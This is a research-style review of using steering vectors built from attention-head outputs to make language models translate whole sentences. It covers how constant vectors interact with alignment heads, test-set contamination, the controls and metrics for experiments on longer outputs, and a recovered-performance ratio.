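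Using the same strength factor for both sets, translation from English into French and Swahili worked best with a factor between 0.5 and 3 in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Negative factors, which push away from the task, were extremely disruptive. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the fewer heads they used, the larger the factor had to be. Additional heads may therefore help partly by pushing harder in the same direction rather than by adding information. Because both sets shared one factor, it remains unclear whether the model would do better with, say, a strong push towards French and a weak one towards translation.

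One demonstration was enough to find the same heads. With no demonstrations, the scores were necessarily low because there was nothing to corrupt. Up to a point, the quality of translations made with vectors followed that of translations made with the same number of demonstrations in the prompt, but it dropped slightly when there were many demonstrations.

Lasnier and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of vectors can compress only so much information from the demonstrations. This limit would explain why the scores stop rising, but not why they fall. A simpler possible explanation is that the averages for large $k$ are noisier. Lasnier and colleagues divided the 997 sentences into non-overlapping groups of $k$ demonstrations and one query, which gives 498 prompts with one demonstration, 166 with five, and only 19 with 50. If they built every set of vectors this way, the averages for large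 $k$ come from few prompts.

Todd and colleagues scored heads on the first token of the answer, which seemed unsafe for sentences because they so often begin with a word like "Les". Lasnier and colleagues compared their own method of choosing the token position with always using the first position, always using the third, and choosing one at random. The most unexpected finding was that the choice made little difference in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. The first position gave the same top two language heads as their method, and even the top translation heads were largely the same for all four methods.

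This makes sense for language heads, because the divergence method will often choose the first position anyway. For translation heads, the reason may be that a signal like "match the source" is present at every position, even where the next token is uninformative. A head that carries this signal would then show some effect at almost any position, and averaging over many sentences would separate it from other heads.

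The choice of token position mattered more for the translations themselves. But with 5% of the heads of each kind, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma translated from English into French about equally well whichever position Lasnier and colleagues used. The first position also did well in medium-sized models, while the smallest did better with later or random positions. So first-token scoring is a reasonable shortcut for finding the heads that identify the task, at least in a large enough model. It would still miss heads that matter only for a particular part of a sentence, such as one that gives "garées" its feminine ending. The divergence method might miss them too, because it also uses one position per sentence.

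### How a constant vector can produce a changing sentence

The inserted vectors are identical at every step, but the output has to be "voitures" at one step and "vertes" at the next, so something else must cause the change. Most plausibly, the vectors keep the task fixed while other attention heads retrieve the right part of the source sentence.

A simplified calculation shows how the two could work together. Suppose a head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with each earlier one, and a vector $v$ has been added to the current position at a lower layer. The score for source word $i$ is then

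$$Q(h_t + v) \cdot K h_i = \underbrace{Q h_t \cdot K h_i}_{\text{changes at each step}} + \underbrace{Q v \cdot K h_i}_{\text{same at each step}}$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are the head's weight matrices. The second term could make source words in general more attractive, while the first picks out the word to translate next.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The prompt and output so far have 20 positions, six of which hold "The green cars were parked outside". The vector adds 3 to the score of each source word, and the state of the current position adds another 2 to the score of the word to be translated next. All other scores are zero. After "Les", the head gives "cars" a share of $e^5 / (e^5 + 5e^3 + 14) \approx 56\%$ of its attention. Without the vector, the share would be $e^2 / (e^2 + 19) \approx 28\%$. One step later, "green" is next and gets about the same share that "cars" had,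 although the vector hasn't changed.

*Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies heads that follow the source in this way, mapping source tokens to target tokens while a model translates. When the model is producing "voitures", for example, such a head attends most strongly to "cars". Every model studied had a small number of these heads, largely the same ones across language pairs. Removing them made translation much worse, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

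The same way of scoring heads has already proved useful for translating speech while the speaker is still talking. The system described in *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) has to identify which source words each piece of output depends on, and it does so using the eight best-aligned heads of a Gemma model for each language pair. These heads' attention visibly follows the source, but in a small diagnostic test only about 17% of it fell on source words, and most of the rest fell on other parts of the prompt.

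*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a related kind of head in tasks where a model has to find a passage in its input and use it in another language. Each head's score depends on a separate language model that matches the output to the passage, but replacing that model changed at most two of the top 15 heads.

The alignment heads are different from the translation heads. Lasnier and colleagues looked for the alignment heads of one small Qwen model among the translation heads they had identified and did not find them, as the account predicts. Patching with averages finds heads whose output is useful even when it stays constant. An alignment head attends to a different word at each step and in each sentence, so its average output should contain little information about any particular word, and restoring that average should help little.

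No experiment has yet connected the two groups. A fairly simple test would be to insert the meaning vectors and measure whether the alignment heads attend more to the source words. If they did, and if disabling those heads removed most of the vectors' benefit, the account would have direct support. For now, it rests on the two groups being separate and both being necessary.

### Many vectors, and a modest baseline

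One per cent of the heads of each kind in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma comes to perhaps 15 to 20 vectors, each at its own layer, so the result is easy to overstate if "steering vectors" is taken to mean one or two. Lasnier and colleagues add these vectors at every generated token, which makes several hundred additions for a 30-token sentence. In the original one-word experiments, Todd and colleagues added a single vector once.

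The obvious missing experiment is to add all the selected outputs together and insert the sum at one layer, as Todd and colleagues do. The closest evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who gained only 1 to 3 BLEU by spreading their refined vector over several heads, which suggests that a single layer might be nearly enough. But their prompts already named both languages, so the vector had less information to supply. It is also unknown how much of the translation quality would remain if the vectors were inserted only once, at the end of the prompt.

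An instruction with no examples is also a fairly weak baseline for a model without instruction training, which usually translates better when given demonstrations. Matching that baseline therefore doesn't mean matching the model's best performance. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the remaining gap to five demonstrations is small on average across ten target languages, but it could be larger in some of them.

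The test conditions were also favourable because the vectors came from the same collection of sentences as the test and from prompts with the same "Q:" and "A:" labels. Function vectors for single words lose some of their effect when the prompt layout changes, and the same might happen here.

The central finding remains that fixed vectors containing nothing about a particular sentence can make a model translate new sentences well, in many languages. It is still unclear how far the number of vectors can be reduced towards one before translation quality falls.

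### Steering the language alone

Other researchers try to control only a model's language, and their vectors are much simpler. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, compute one vector for each language at one layer. They run the same questions and answers through the model in English and in the other language, average the residual stream over all tokens, and take the difference:

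$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \bar{h}_i^{\text{other}} - \bar{h}_i^{\text{English}} \right)$$

The vector is added only to tokens in the prompt, usually to English demonstrations that precede a question in another language. This is meant to make the demonstrations more useful for that question. On school maths problems in 12 languages, adding the vector raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 61.0% to 65.9%. Demonstrations in the question's own language gave 68.2%.

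Some of the gain did not depend on using the right language's vector. A random vector of the same length reached 62.4% and the vector of the most distant language reached 62.1%, both above the score without a vector. The vector of the most closely related language reached 63.6%. About 3.5 of the 4.9 points therefore depend on having the right vector, which is a useful but fairly small effect.

The demonstrations in these maths problems keep their worked reasoning in English, and the score depends on whether the final answer is right. So the experiment shows that a single vector can carry usable information about a language, but not that it can make a model write a long text in that language, let alone translate. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) include translation in their tests of a different technique, which steers the model with internal features specific to one language. They point out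 that earlier work on such features left unclear how steering affects output quality and how it compares with prompting.

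## How to test longer outputs: data, controls and scores

The experiments on word pairs and on whole sentences used different models, prompts, insertion schedules and scores, so comparing their results can't show how output length affects how well a vector works. A better experiment would use one model and one translation direction, say English to French, and change as little as possible except the length of the answer.

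### One task at five lengths

Longer answers tend to contain rarer words and harder grammar. To limit this, researchers could write test items in families that share their vocabulary:

| Step | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| One-token word | green | vert |
| Multi-token word | parked | garé |
| Phrase | green cars | voitures vertes |
| Short sentence | The green cars were parked outside | Les voitures vertes étaient garées dehors |
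| Long sentence | The green cars were parked outside because the garage was full | Les voitures vertes étaient garées dehors parce que le garage était plein |

Researchers should count length with the tested model's own tokenizer. Every step should use the same question-and-answer layout and the same number of demonstrations.

With 200 such families, the standard error of a yes-or-no score is at most 3.5 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.25/200}$). The test could then detect a drop of about ten points between two steps, but not a much smaller one. Grammar still gets harder over the steps, so the vector's score at each step has to be compared with the few-shot score at the same step.

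### Data for each step

Public data cover the two ends of this range better than the middle.

| Data | Size and languages | Licence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs from Todd and colleagues | About 5,000 pairs each from English into French, German and Spanish | Not stated on the project page | One accepted answer per word |
| New phrases and short sentences | For example, 200 families per language | Chosen by whoever writes them | Cost; artificial sentences |
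| FLORES-200 | 997 development and 1,012 test sentences; about 200 languages | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Public since 2022 |
| WMT24++ | 998 English paragraphs; 54 other languages | Apache 2.0 | Paragraphs, not sentences |
| WMT25 | 52 to 94 segments per domain from English; 31 language pairs | Sources openly licensed or in the public domain | About 100 words per segment |
| WMT26 | 3,277 documents in 16 of its language pairs | Free for research | Ten of those pairs have no human reference |

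Todd and colleagues' project page links to the word lists. Splitting them by the number of tokens in the French word gives the first two steps, though words with more tokens will also be rarer on average.

FLORES-200 is the natural choice for testing sentences because its development and test sets are already separate. WMT (2026) gives the licence for FLORES+, the version that volunteers now maintain. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) builds its steering vectors from the development sentences and scores them only on the test sentences, as Lasnier and colleagues do. Researchers should also choose the layer and strength on development data, because trying 20 settings on the test sentences and reporting the best one will overstate the vector's effect.

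The newer WMT sets suit only the longest step. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes segments that keep whole paragraphs together, unsplit into sentences. English news segments have 95 words on average, or about four sentences. The WMT26 documents are even harder to use. In the portion that *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) uses, 2,090 of the 3,277 documents are speech-recognition transcripts, and others contain web or software markup that the translation has to preserve.

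A base model with a few billion parameters needs test sentences it can translate when properly prompted, because otherwise a vector has no performance to recover. *North Small Translate* (2026), which presents a translation model from Cohere, calls WMT24++ significantly easier than WMT26 and mostly "solved" by the best systems. That makes WMT24++ a poor way to rank those systems, but its easier sentences suit tests of vectors in such a base model.

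Long answers to other tasks would show whether the findings are particular to translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that covers 30 languages and includes open-ended generation and cross-lingual summarization. The 2026 edition (WMT, 2026) covers 24 languages, and one of its tasks is to write an abstract of around 200 words for a research paper. These prompts state the task, so a researcher would have to remove the instruction before testing a vector. Using five whole papers as demonstrations would also make the prompt impractically long, and good abstracts of the same paper differ widely, so a grader would have to judge them. QuiteAFew has shorter inputs but also needs a grader. Copying a sentence in capital letters is less interesting, but a program can check every word of the answer, at any length.

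### Test sentences the model may have seen

If a model has memorized a reference translation, even a weak intervention with a vector may make the model reproduce it, and this recall would look like translation.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, show how much training on test data can inflate translation scores. Bloomz, a multilingual model whose fine-tuning data included FLORES-200, scored 40 to 90 BLEU when translating those sentences into eight of the 15 languages tested. On two other datasets, it scored close to zero from English into three of those eight languages, Malayalam, Odia and Tamil. Bloomz mainly memorized the target text, so its scores are also inflated for new source languages. Rewording the source doesn't reliably prevent this. When the source sentences were another model's translations from Portuguese, Bloomz still scored above 60 BLEU from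 several languages into Tamil.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed little sign of contamination in the same tests. That is reassuring for one model, but says nothing about Gemma 3 or Qwen3.

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect by deliberately adding translation test data to the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Adding source sentences paired with their translations inflated BLEU by up to 30 points in the larger model, and on average 2.5 times as much as in the smaller one. Adding only the sources or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects. This fits the findings on Bloomz if a model has to see a translation paired with some source before another version of that source can lead the model to reproduce that translation.

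Accidental overlap is also common. Before their experiments, Kocyigit and colleagues searched their public training data and found the source sentence, its translation or both for around 10% of their test examples. They removed 900 of 3,036 FLORES examples in three low-resource languages, probably the same 300 English sentences for each language.

Changing the names in a source sentence is an easy way to check whether a model is translating or reciting a memorized translation. When Tan and colleagues replaced all the names in the source, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 BLEU. But Llama also lost about 10, because they still scored against the original reference, which contains the old names. Replacing the names in the reference too would make the check more reliable. A model that translates should then score about as well as before, while one that recites will often write the old name.

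The safest protection is a test set newer than the model. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025. The WMT25 organizers collected their English texts between February and April 2025 and had them translated afterwards, so those translations can't have been in Gemma 3's training data. For models trained since, the equivalent is WMT26, whose test data was scheduled for release in June 2026 (WMT, 2026). A practical compromise is to run the full experiment on FLORES-200 and repeat the main comparison on a few hundred recent sentences, split by hand from their paragraphs.

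### Crossing the vectors with the outputs

Suppose a word-pair vector fails on sentences. The cause could be that it came from words, or that no vector built this way works on sentences in that model. Two sources and two targets separate these explanations:

| | Tested on words | Tested on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| **Vector from word pairs** | Confirms that the method works in this model | Shows whether a signal from words is enough for sentences |
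| **Vector from sentence pairs** | Shows whether sentences provide the same basic signal | Shows what a matching source adds |

The lower left cell, which tests sentence vectors on words, has received the least attention, but we need it to interpret the others. If sentence vectors work on both words and sentences while word vectors work only on words, sentence pairs supply something that word pairs lack. If each kind of vector works only on outputs of the length it was extracted from, the vectors probably encode the form of the answer along with the task.

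To compare vectors from word prompts and sentence prompts, it would be better to fix one set of attention heads and average their outputs separately over each kind of prompt. Ranking heads separately for words and sentences would change both the heads and their average outputs at once. A second run could then use separately ranked heads. In both runs, the search for heads should use both of Lasnier and colleagues' corrupted prompts.

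Each vector should also be tested in two forms, as a single sum inserted at one layer and as separate head outputs inserted at their own layers. Both forms use the same head outputs, so any difference in results comes from where those outputs enter the model. Two sources, two targets and two forms give eight conditions, or 16 when each is run both with a single insertion and with insertion at every token. Eight of these 16 conditions test sentences, and running them on 1,012 FLORES sentences requires about 8,100 translations per language direction, a modest amount of computing.

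### Controls

Even a large improvement over a bare prompt has several possible explanations. Each control below keeps part of the intervention and removes the rest.

| Control | What it keeps | What it rules out if the real vector does much better |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal norm | Size, layer and schedule | Any disturbance of that size would help |
| Vector from shuffled demonstrations | Heads, layout, output language and type of answer | The gain comes from layout or from French alone |
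| English-German vector, scored on French | Heads, layout and the task of translating | The vector only requests translation in general |
| Antonym vector of equal norm | Heads and layout | Any vector from a question-and-answer task would help |
| Correct first token, no vector | The opening of the answer | The vector only starts the sentence |

A random control vector should have the same norm (length) as the real one, because a longer vector can have a larger effect whatever its direction. If the real vector consists of separate head outputs, the control needs one random vector per layer, each with a matching norm. A single random draw could score unusually high or low by chance, so ten draws are better than one.

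For sentences, shuffling means pairing each English sentence with the French translation of a different one. A vector from these prompts may well make the model write French. If the model writes as much French as it does with the real vector but translates much worse, the real vector also carries information about matching the output to the source.

The English-German control should be scored against both German and French references. If its vector is language-specific, it should produce mostly German. If it produces as much French as the English-French vector does, something other than the vector is determining the target language.

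In a longer output, the vector may contribute only the first word, after which the model continues from the text alone. To test this, the researcher adds the first token of the reference translation, such as "Les", to the bare prompt and lets the model continue without the vector. If the result is as good as with the vector, the vector contributed only the first word. All conditions have to start with the same token, and the score should exclude it so that no condition gets credit for a word the researcher supplied. Because the steered model might choose a different first word from the reference, a second version of the test starts with the steered model's own first token, then removes the vector and lets the model continue.

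One supplied token does not always indicate the output language. "Les" indicates French, but a name such as "Aristarchus" indicates no language. Experimenters should therefore repeat the control with three and with five supplied tokens to show how much text can replace the vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests that the first token may be enough to predict whether steering will work on many longer answers, such as "Par" for "Paris, France", but it leaves systematic tests on multi-token answers to future work. This is plausible for a city but much less plausible for a sentence that begins with "Les".

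### What passing a check proves

A vector can pass the usual checks and still perform the wrong task. In a 2026 experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was given demonstrations that moved a month forward by a fixed number, so that with a shift of three, March became June. Some of the vectors came from prompts that used only four different months. The model could do the task from these demonstrations, two vectors from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, and inserting the vector raised accuracy on prompts without demonstrations from 8% to 26%. But with the worst set of months, about 95% of the outputs were the month just before or after the one in the question, regardless of the intended shift. Those answers are correct for a shift of eleven or one, which helped to hide the failure in the average accuracy.

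The cause was too little variety in the demonstrations. With few distinct months, the model could follow the demonstrations more easily, but the extracted vector got worse. Sentence demonstrations could have a similar problem if they all come from one news topic or all begin with "The", so they should vary in topic, length and opening words.

It also helps to list in advance the wrong outputs that could be mistaken for successful ones. For English-French translation, these include translations into another language, French text on the same subject, and repetitions or paraphrases of the English. Researchers could sort a sample of outputs into these groups, then subtract the share of the most common wrong type from the share of actual French translations. A vector that produces 45% translations and 40% loosely related French would score only 5 points, even though it would easily beat a bare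 prompt.

The right output also doesn't show that the model is working as it does with demonstrations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, began with a case where an edit does change the working state. They trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one, then altered the model's internal representation of a written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% or 91% of cases, depending on the version of the task. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state rather than a ready-made answer.

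They then tested function vectors on two ordinary tasks, past tense in a Qwen model and English-Spanish word translation in a Llama model, using 64 new prompts with shuffled demonstrations for each. As a reference, they replaced the last token's state with the state from a correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every layer above it. The table gives each intervention's effect as a share of the effect of this replacement.

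| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English-Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Random vector, same norm as the function vector | 0.175 | Within −0.316 to 0.085 |
| Other structured vectors, same norm | 0.612 to 0.665 | Within −0.316 to 0.085 |

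The "natural change" is the typical difference between the states for the correct and the shuffled prompt at that layer. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as large as this change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, so they did not simply restore the state that good demonstrations would have produced.

Copying the natural state at layer 8 may have done little because the chosen layers, 7 and 8, are low in the model. A function vector collects outputs from heads that may lie much higher, and the natural state at layer 8 would not yet contain what those heads add later. The experiment also covers only one-word answers in two settings, both chosen because steering worked well. Still, the result means that in a sentence test, good French from a steered model would not prove that the vector recreates the state that demonstrations produce.

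In the Qwen column, other structured vectors, including one for a different task, did slightly better than the real past-tense vector, while the random vector did much worse. A researcher using only a random control would have concluded that the past-tense vector was specific to the past tense. The controls should therefore include the antonym vector, and researchers should report the inserted vector's norm next to the natural change at the same layer.

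Shih and colleagues also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it only a few layers later removed the task-specific effect, so the model had not quickly converted the vector into a task state that lasted without it. A sentence version of this test would add the vector for the first five tokens, then stop and restore the stored keys and values at those positions to what they would be without it. Any remaining ability to translate would have to come from the text.

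### Scores that mislead on long outputs

Exact match becomes useless as answers get longer, because a correct translation has more chances to differ from the reference. Suppose a perfect translator chooses at random between two equally good wordings, one of which is in the reference. If a sentence has one such choice, the translation will match the reference 50% of the time. If it has five, the translation will match only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Exact match can still be used for single words if the list of accepted answers includes synonyms.

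BLEU has the opposite limitation, since it can't sensibly score a one-word answer. The experiment needs at least one score that works at every step. A suitable choice is chrF++, which Lasnier and colleagues report as an additional measure. It mainly compares short sequences of characters, so it gives partial credit for "verte" where the reference has "vertes".

Overlap scores can also miss failures of adequacy, where a translation doesn't keep the meaning of the source. For example, "Les voitures n'étaient pas garées dehors" shares most of its words with a reference without the negation but means the opposite. Trained metrics such as COMET and MetricX fail in other ways.

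Kanojia and colleagues collected translations from seven models and used two reference-free metrics to choose the best one for each document. In 154 of 3,277 cases, a language-identification program labelled the chosen translation as the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian mistaken for Malay, which leaves 145 real errors. For 51 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, the chosen translation was in Russian. The metrics gave high scores to fluent text with the right meaning, regardless of its language, so a vector that produced good Spanish instead of French could score very well. Giving the metric a French reference should help, but a separate language check is still necessary.

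*Multilingual Steering by Design* is right to report separate scores for language, overlap and meaning, because an average over all outputs can hide a decline in quality. Suppose sentences are scored from 0 to 100, and outputs in the wrong language get 2. If a weak vector produces French half the time and those French outputs average 30, the overall average is 16. If a stronger vector produces French 90% of the time but those outputs average only 20, the overall average rises to 18.2 even though the French is much worse.

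Researchers can separate the two effects by reporting the share of outputs in French, then comparing quality only on the sentences that come out in French under both conditions. If they averaged the quality of each condition's French outputs separately, the weak vector could score too high, because it may produce French mainly for easy sentences. They can detect outputs that switch language partway by running the language identifier on the beginning and end separately, although it is less reliable on short fragments.

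Researchers should also fix the target language in advance. Leaving it open, as Laiyk and colleagues did, gives a useful extra measure but can't replace the score against French.

Automatic metrics should be adequate for showing that a vector works far better than a bare prompt, but not for showing that it works as well as demonstrations. On the human ratings from WMT25, Kanojia and colleagues found that MetricX's scores matched human preferences between two translations only 58% of the time. *North Small Translate* also reports that xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human judgement well. Both results concern mostly strong systems, and Kanojia and colleagues found that the metrics do separate usable translations from broken ones. For the comparison with demonstrations, bilingual raters would have to judge the outputs without knowing which method produced them.

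### Recovered performance

A BLEU score of 24 could be excellent for one model and poor for another. A more useful number is the share of the gap between a bare prompt and a prompt with demonstrations that the vector closes:

$$R = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{few-shot} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

For example, if the steered model scores 24 BLEU, the bare prompt 3 and the few-shot prompt 33, then $R = (24 - 3)/(33 - 3) = 0.70$. $R$ is 0 when the steered model scores the same as the bare prompt, 1 when it scores the same as the few-shot prompt, and above 1 when it scores higher than the few-shot prompt. The formula also works for MetricX, where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

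Scoring the controls with $R$ too is more informative than reporting the vector's 0.70 alone. If the correct first token alone gave 12 BLEU, that control's $R$ would be 0.30, and the vector would account for the other 0.40 of the gap.

The ratio $R$ becomes unstable when demonstrations hardly help. In Wang and colleagues' Chinese-English results, the zero-shot prompt scored 17.1 BLEU, one demonstration raised this to 18.9, and the best vector gave 14.7. Here $R$ is −1.33, which exaggerates a loss of 2.4 BLEU from the zero-shot score. Researchers should always report the three underlying scores and leave out $R$ when the denominator is small. They should compute $R$ from averages over all sentences, since the denominator for a single sentence can be zero. Resampling the sentences a few thousand times, as Shih and colleagues do for their similar measure, gives an interval around $R$.

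Contamination pushes $R$ towards 1. If memorized references add 10 BLEU to both the steered and the few-shot score but not to the bare prompt, $R$ in the example rises to $(34 - 3)/(43 - 3) = 0.78$, even though the vector works no better.

The same ratio can also be computed at each position of a sentence, which avoids comparing easy short sentences with hard long ones. Using teacher forcing, let $\ell_i$ be the average log-probability of the $i$-th reference token. Then

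$$R_i = \frac{\ell_i^{\text{steered}} - \ell_i^{\text{zero-shot}}}{\ell_i^{\text{few-shot}} - \ell_i^{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

Again with invented numbers, suppose the first token has a log-probability of −6 on the bare prompt, −2 with the vector and −1 with demonstrations, so $R_1 = 0.8$. At the fifteenth token, the three values are −2, −1.7 and −1, so $R_{15} = 0.3$. There, the vector closes less than a third of the gap between the bare prompt and demonstrations. The steered model still predicts this token better than the first, but mostly because of the preceding text. This measure relies on teacher forcing, so it can't replace scores for freely generated translations.

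### Which results would support which claim

We can conclude that a vector makes the right first token more likely if first-token accuracy is clearly higher with it than with the shuffled, other-language and antonym vectors. This should hold for sentences as well as words, with several acceptable openings per sentence. Even a perfect result would not support any stronger claim if supplying the first token alone led to equally good continuations.

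The claim that a vector steers a long output holds only if the output is in French at the end of the sentence as well as at the beginning. Target-language accuracy should stay high as the answers get longer, and it should be higher than when only the first token is supplied, especially for sentences that open with a name. The claim can hold even if the translations are poor. But if the English-German vector produced just as much French, the results would support only the weaker claim that the vector steers towards translation in general.

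To claim that a vector matches demonstrations, researchers would need an $R$ close to 1 on adequacy at every length, because an average over lengths could hide a decline on long sentences. A high $R$ on BLEU alone would not be enough. They should decide how close to 1 is sufficient before the experiment, for example by requiring the whole 95% interval to lie above 0.9. They would also need to find that raters don't prefer the few-shot translations and that the steered outputs match those from an instructed prompt.

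The crossed design would also help explain a failure. If $R$ falls with length after a single insertion but not when the vector is inserted at every token, the effect is fading. If it falls under both schedules, the vector probably lacks something that long sentences need, or inserting it at every token is doing damage, which a lower strength should reduce. If inserting the head outputs separately works but inserting their sum does not, the layer of insertion matters. If only sentence vectors work on sentences, word pairs are the wrong data to extract them from.
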